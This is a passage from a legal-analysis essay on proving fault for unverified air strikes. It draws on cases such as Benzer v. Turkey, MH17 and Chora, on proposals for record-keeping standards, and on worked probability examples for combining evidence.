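| Criminal court | Beyond reasonable doubt | The prosecutor throughout | National prosecutors can often seize records; most international ones depend on states |

### What each forum can decide

The officer running an internal inquiry can read the classified chat and question the crew. But the officer serves in the force under review, and may accept, without hearing anyone argue the opposite, that there was no time to check.

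A civilian-harm assessment determines only whether the force's strike harmed civilians, not why nobody verified the target. Families may not know what they have to show. Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey (2025), in *Civilian harm mitigation in large-scale combat operations*, found no public evidence of the method Britain uses to investigate reports of harm, except where someone alleges a crime. They recommend that the Ministry of Defence publish its criteria for judging whether a report is credible.

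UN investigators need less certainty than a court. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the UN commission on Ukraine asks whether "an objective and ordinary prudent observer" would have reasonable grounds to conclude that the facts occurred. Experts from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe considered a similar standard met when at least two credible primary sources independently confirmed a fact. The judges gave great weight to both bodies' factual findings but reached their own legal conclusions. The UN mission's finding on Minab is closer to a charge than to a verdict, because "reasonable grounds to believe" is also the International Criminal Court's test for an arrest warrant.

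The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state violated the European Convention on Human Rights, not whether a person is guilty. Its *Q&A* (2025) on the Ukraine judgment states that the court "is not a criminal tribunal". The court's standard of proof sounds like that of a criminal trial, but strong and consistent inferences can meet it.

A criminal prosecutor has to prove every element of the crime, including what the accused knew or intended, and may have little evidence. Nasu notes in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* that the Yugoslavia tribunal could order states to hand over information because it acted under the UN Security Council's binding powers. Other international courts can only expect cooperation in good faith. In 2006 the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, citing a lack of information, did not find a reasonable basis for believing that civilian casualties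 in Iraq had been clearly excessive. Even at the Yugoslavia tribunal, appeals judges overturned a finding about an attack on the town of Vitez, partly because the circumstances of the fighting were too unclear.

### Benzer and the missing flight log

Courts normally expect whoever makes an allegation to prove it. This is hard for survivors of an air strike because, although they can describe the bombs, they have no power to demand the flight plan.

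On 26 March 1994, an attack killed 38 people in Kuşkonar and Koçağılı, two villages in south-east Turkey. In *Benzer and Others v. Turkey* (2013), the survivors told the European Court of Human Rights that Turkish military aircraft had bombed them. The government blamed the PKK, the Kurdish armed group it was fighting, and relied on letters in which air force commanders denied that any aircraft had flown in the area that day. A military prosecutor had closed the case in Turkey in 2006 because of one such denial and the villagers' inability to name the type of plane.

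In 2009 the court asked Turkey for the entire investigation file. Turkey left out a flight log, which the survivors sent to the court in June 2012. The log and its covering letter recorded missions to places ten nautical miles west and north-west of the city of Şırnak, almost exactly where the villages lay. The aircraft reached their targets at 11:00 and 11:20, and the villagers had described a late-morning attack. The aircraft carried bombs of 227 and 454 kilograms, and some villagers had said the bombs were as big as a table. When the court asked for comments on the log, the government replied only that an investigation was continuing.

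The European Court of Human Rights relaxes the usual burden of proof when only the state has information that could confirm or refute a claim. The applicants must first make a prima facie case, one that would succeed if unanswered. If the government then withholds crucial documents, it must show why they could not support the applicants' case or give a convincing account of what happened. Turkey did neither, and the judges inferred from its silence that the log was important and found that the air force had bombed the villages.

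The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Turkey had violated the right to life. It also found that Turkey had breached Article 38 of the Convention, which requires states to help the court establish the facts, and said that Turkey should open an effective criminal investigation using the log.

The case supports inferences from absent records less strongly than it may seem to, because the log was no longer missing by the time of the judgment and would have been strong evidence even if Turkey had submitted it promptly. The case also concerned who had dropped the bombs rather than why nobody had checked the villages. Turkey denied the attack altogether, so it never argued that the attack had been urgent.

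### Inferring that nobody checked

The judgment on Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile shot down over Ukraine in 2014, deals more directly with a missing check. The European Court of Human Rights noted that only Russia knew how the crew had identified their target and whether they had verified it. The Dutch government explained that the launcher's radar could recognise friendly military aircraft but classed everything else as an enemy, including airliners. Investigators had asked Russia about the crew and sought to interview the commander of an anti-aircraft brigade. Russia refused, saying there was too little evidence of its involvement. The judges found this reason implausible and inferred that nobody had taken any other measure to verify the target.

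That inference covers what the crew failed to do, but not why. The judges accepted that the crew had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military plane. They did not have to decide whether an honest and reasonable mistake would have excused Russia, because there was no evidence that anyone had done what was feasible to avoid one. A state's silence can therefore help prove that it broke the duty to verify without proving strategic avoidance.

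A state can also lose because it cannot find its evidence. In June 2007, during the battle of Chora in Afghanistan, Dutch forces bombed a walled residential compound, killing 18 people. Survivors and relatives sued the Dutch state. ICRC's *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)* reprints parts of the 2022 judgment by a court in The Hague. According to the Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan*, the judges asked whether the commander could reasonably have decided to attack on the information available at the time. The state argued that Taliban fighters had been firing from the compound, but Courthouse News reports that more than 12 hours had passed since they were last active there. The judges found too little data to justify treating the compound as a military target.

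The Dutch defence minister later told parliament that there must have been intelligence identifying the compound as a target, but that the state could not substantiate this. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Chora Plaintiffs vs the Dutch State*, the minister decided not to appeal and agreed to pay compensation. It is unclear whether the intelligence was lost or never existed. The ruling made the state bear the consequences of that uncertainty, which seems fair in a claim for compensation, since the survivors could not have kept the records.

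Nasu, a law professor at West Point, disagrees. Nasu argues that the Chora ruling and several UN reports on Gaza and Lebanon infer violations from the results of attacks, which shifts the burden of proof to armed forces that may be unable to reveal their reasons. Joint Afghan and UN investigators had concluded that the force used at Chora was not disproportionate, although that does not settle whether the compound was a military target. Nasu prefers to rely on patterns, such as a repeated lack of reconnaissance, because a single missing check may not have been feasible.

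Rulings by the commission that arbitrated claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia support both sides of this debate. The commission refused to infer a violation from civilian casualties alone and looked for frequent or pervasive misconduct, as Nasu recommends. *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency* (Lubin, 2022) describes another ruling, on a claim in which Eritrea refused to disclose information that only it had or could obtain. In that case, the commission considered itself entitled to draw adverse inferences, meaning conclusions against the party that withholds evidence.

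A state's refusal to release its records is stronger evidence of fault if the state rarely refuses when it has done nothing wrong. If an air force withholds its logs in 95 percent of cases where it is innocent and in every case where it is at fault, its refusal is almost worthless as evidence, because it is only 1.05 times as likely when the air force is at fault as when it is innocent. If another air force withholds them in 10 percent of innocent cases and 80 percent of guilty ones, its refusal is eight times as likely when it is at fault. If judges treated refusals only as evidence, the most secretive states would therefore lose the least by refusing. This is why adverse inferences are partly a way to make states produce their records.

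### Where the European court can reach

Most victims of air strikes cannot use these rules, because the Convention binds only its European member states, not the United States or Israel. The court's jurisdiction was clear in Benzer, where Turkey had bombed its own territory, and in the MH17 case, where Russia controlled the launch site.

Attacks abroad are harder to challenge in court. In Banković (2001), the court found that a NATO air strike in Yugoslavia had not brought its victims within the attacking states' jurisdiction. In 2021 it found that Russia had no jurisdiction over the five days of active fighting in Georgia in 2008, because nobody controls an area while armies fight over it "in a context of chaos".

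In its 2025 Ukraine judgment, the European Court of Human Rights went further and accepted jurisdiction over Russian attacks across Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, because Russia had planned them strategically and meant to take authority and control. But three months later, in *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), the court again excluded the five days of fighting in Georgia from jurisdiction. It still held Russia responsible for failing to investigate the death of a photojournalist during those days.

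Victims may therefore be able to challenge a poor investigation but not the strike itself, and Hanan v. Germany concerned only the investigation. A strike like the one at Hawija, by a state that was not trying to take over the area, would probably still be outside the court's jurisdiction. Victims who win may not be paid either, since Russia has told the court that it does not intend to comply with the court's judgments.

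American courts are also hard to use. Lubin cites the case of Ahmed Salem bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni imam who preached against al-Qaeda and died in an American drone strike in 2012. A relative received $100,000 in condolence money, but an appeals court in Washington dismissed the family's case in 2017, reasoning that decisions about such strikes belong to the president. The families in Minab could face the same obstacle.

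### Judging how an agency works

Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, proposes requiring states to compensate victims when state intelligence work falls below the standard of a "reasonable intelligence agency". At present, a commander who reasonably relied on a faulty intelligence file may have broken no rule, and nobody examines the people who produced it. Lubin would extend the duties in Article 57 to those people and examine how well they verified and documented their work.

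In November 2019 an Israeli strike killed a family of eight in Deir al-Balah, in Gaza. The military had listed the site as an armed group's infrastructure and had not reviewed that entry. The newspaper Haaretz, which Lubin quotes, reported that "at no stage was the area checked for the presence of civilians". Israeli officials called the strike an innocent mistake. Under Lubin's standard their sincerity would not matter, because a reasonable agency would have reviewed the entry and checked the site.

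A reviewer assessing verification would ask how recent the intelligence was, whether other sources contradicted it, and whether anyone had argued against it. Lubin suggests a presumption that drone video alone, or intercepts alone, cannot justify a strike, though the state could rebut it. The bombing of the abbey at Monte Cassino, Italy, in February 1944 shows the danger of relying on one source. Allied intelligence had intercepted a German officer asking whether the "Abt" was in the monastery. The word means abbot, but the translator took it for the abbreviation of a military unit. The translator also left out the end of the answer, which said the abbot was there with the monks. A colonel who asked to see the whole intercept discovered the error too late to stop the bombing.

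Lubin would expect less of a platoon that comes under unexpected fire, or a crew that sees a launcher emerge from hiding, than of people who plan a strike for weeks. Agencies would also have to keep records of their decisions and disclose enough for outsiders to judge them. Poor records would then help prove a breach of the standard, even if nobody could tell whether a gap in the file hid a choice not to look.

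The standard is a proposal, and Lubin excludes from it faults that result from limited budgets and staff. A state that had dismissed its analysts might therefore argue that those who remained did their best.

Margulies, a law professor at Roger Williams University, offers a response to that argument in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*. Margulies argues that the duty of constant care already requires states to make systematic efforts to reduce civilian harm. For example, a commander who has only blurry video because of poor supply planning may have done nothing unlawful, but the state still has to address the planning. Since the duty requires only good faith, Margulies proposes benchmarks to give it more substance. A state would set goals based on best practice and try to preserve or restore its own best past performance.

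The methods come from administrative law. Before changing a policy, the state would assess its likely effects on civilians in a "civilian impact statement", give reasons for its choice, and invite comments from other parts of government and outside groups. Under this process, Pentagon officials would have had to explain why the remaining civilian-harm staff were enough before cutting the rest. A later reviewer could compare that explanation with Central Command's warning. Secret operations would limit outside comment, and a state could write the statement as a formality, but even a poor statement would show what officials had considered.

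### A record for every claim of urgency

Margulies also observes that some American units used claims of self-defence against imminent threats to bypass the normal process. One response would be to require commanders who claim urgency to produce a record made at the time. It could be a few spoken words explaining why the target was about to leave or who was in danger. Commanders know their own reasons and can record them with little effort, but without such a rule, those with something to hide are safest leaving no record.

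The strongest objection to treating a missing record as proof of avoidance is that honest people also lose records. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 unchecked strikes were urgent and the other 200 were cases of avoidance. If records are missing for 10 percent of the urgent strikes and 40 percent of the others, each group has 80 missing records. A court that inferred avoidance from every missing record would be wrong in half of those 160 cases.

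The consequences of a missing record should therefore depend on the forum. In a compensation claim, the state could have to prove urgency in some other way or pay. A military disciplinary body could punish the failure to keep the record without deciding what it would have shown. A criminal court should treat the missing record as only one piece of evidence, because the International Criminal Court's statute protects the accused from any reversal of the burden of proof. At most, the accused might have to point to some evidence of urgency, such as a radio call, and the prosecutor would then have to disprove the claim. Many national courts treat self-defence this way. Soldiers under fire should be able to explain their decisions afterwards, and an officer should not be penalised because headquarters deleted a file.

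Secrecy can justify restricting who reads a record, but it is a poor reason to let a state rely on one that nobody outside the force may see. A judge or inspector with security clearance could read such a record in private. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, about mines in Albanian waters, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the International Court of Justice drew no conclusion against Britain. The European Court of Human Rights took a stricter view in Benzer, where military authorities gave the survivors' lawyer only selected documents. It considered this attempt to withhold the file serious enough by itself to breach the duty to investigate.

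The rule could also lead officers to write "target about to move" before every strike to protect themselves, or to hesitate over the wording in a real emergency. Limiting the requirement to strikes that skip the normal checks would reduce the burden. If 40 of a unit's 50 urgent notes concern buildings, which cannot move, the phrase has probably become routine. With these limits, the rule is worth adopting for state liability and discipline, where a mistake leads to an undeserved payment or reprimand rather than a prison sentence.

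### Combining two pieces of evidence

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer examines a strike on a house that nobody checked. Audits of similar strikes suggest a 20 percent probability (odds of 1 to 4) that officers were avoiding a check. The sensor-tasking log has a gap in the hour before the strike, and such gaps are twice as common when officers are avoiding a check. Other records show that nobody requested an idle drone nearby, which is five times as common in cases of avoidance.

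If the two signs are independent, the reviewer multiplies the starting odds by both numbers:

1/4 × 2 × 5 = 2.5

The odds are now 2.5 to 1 in favour of avoidance, or about 71 percent. That is enough to find that avoidance was more likely than not, and probably enough for reasonable grounds to believe it, but too low for a conviction. Courts put no number on "beyond reasonable doubt", but lawyers pressed for one often say 90 percent or more. Reaching 90 percent would take odds of 9 to 1, so the reviewer would need another independent piece of evidence at least 3.6 times as likely under avoidance as under lack of time.

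Multiplying is a mistake if one event can cause both signs. A failed communications link could stop the log from recording and prevent the officer from requesting the drone. The table applies the same figures to 1,000 strikes. Its last row assumes that the link fails in 7.5 percent of strikes, whatever the officer's motive, and that each failure produces both signs.

| | Avoidance | Other reasons |
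|---|---|---|
| All strikes | 200 | 800 |
| Gap in the log | 80 | 160 |
| Idle drone that nobody requested | 100 | 80 |
| Both signs, if they are independent | 40 | 16 |
| Both signs, if a failed link can cause both | 45 | 63 |

Each sign is as common as before, but the two now appear together much more often in innocent cases. The odds fall to 45 to 63, a probability of about 42 percent, which no longer meets the "more likely than not" standard. The first calculation counted the effects of one failure as two separate pieces of evidence.

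The reviewer should then check the routine network record to see whether the link was working, which could matter more than the two suspicious signs together. If the link had failed, both signs have an innocent explanation and the probability of avoidance returns to 20 percent. If it was working, the reviewer can discard the cases in which it failed, 15 of avoidance and 60 others. That leaves about 30 cases of avoidance and three others, which raises the probability to roughly 92 percent.

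The result also depends on the starting odds. With odds of 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 4, the two signs would raise the probability of avoidance to only 34 percent, even if they were independent. An accused officer could fairly object that audits of other people's strikes are not evidence about this one. A force deciding which files to investigate can use such figures more freely than a court deciding guilt. Even if a court accepted the 92 percent, that figure would be only the probability of avoidance. Avoidance is not itself a crime, so the prosecutor would still have to prove the knowledge or intent that the charge requires.
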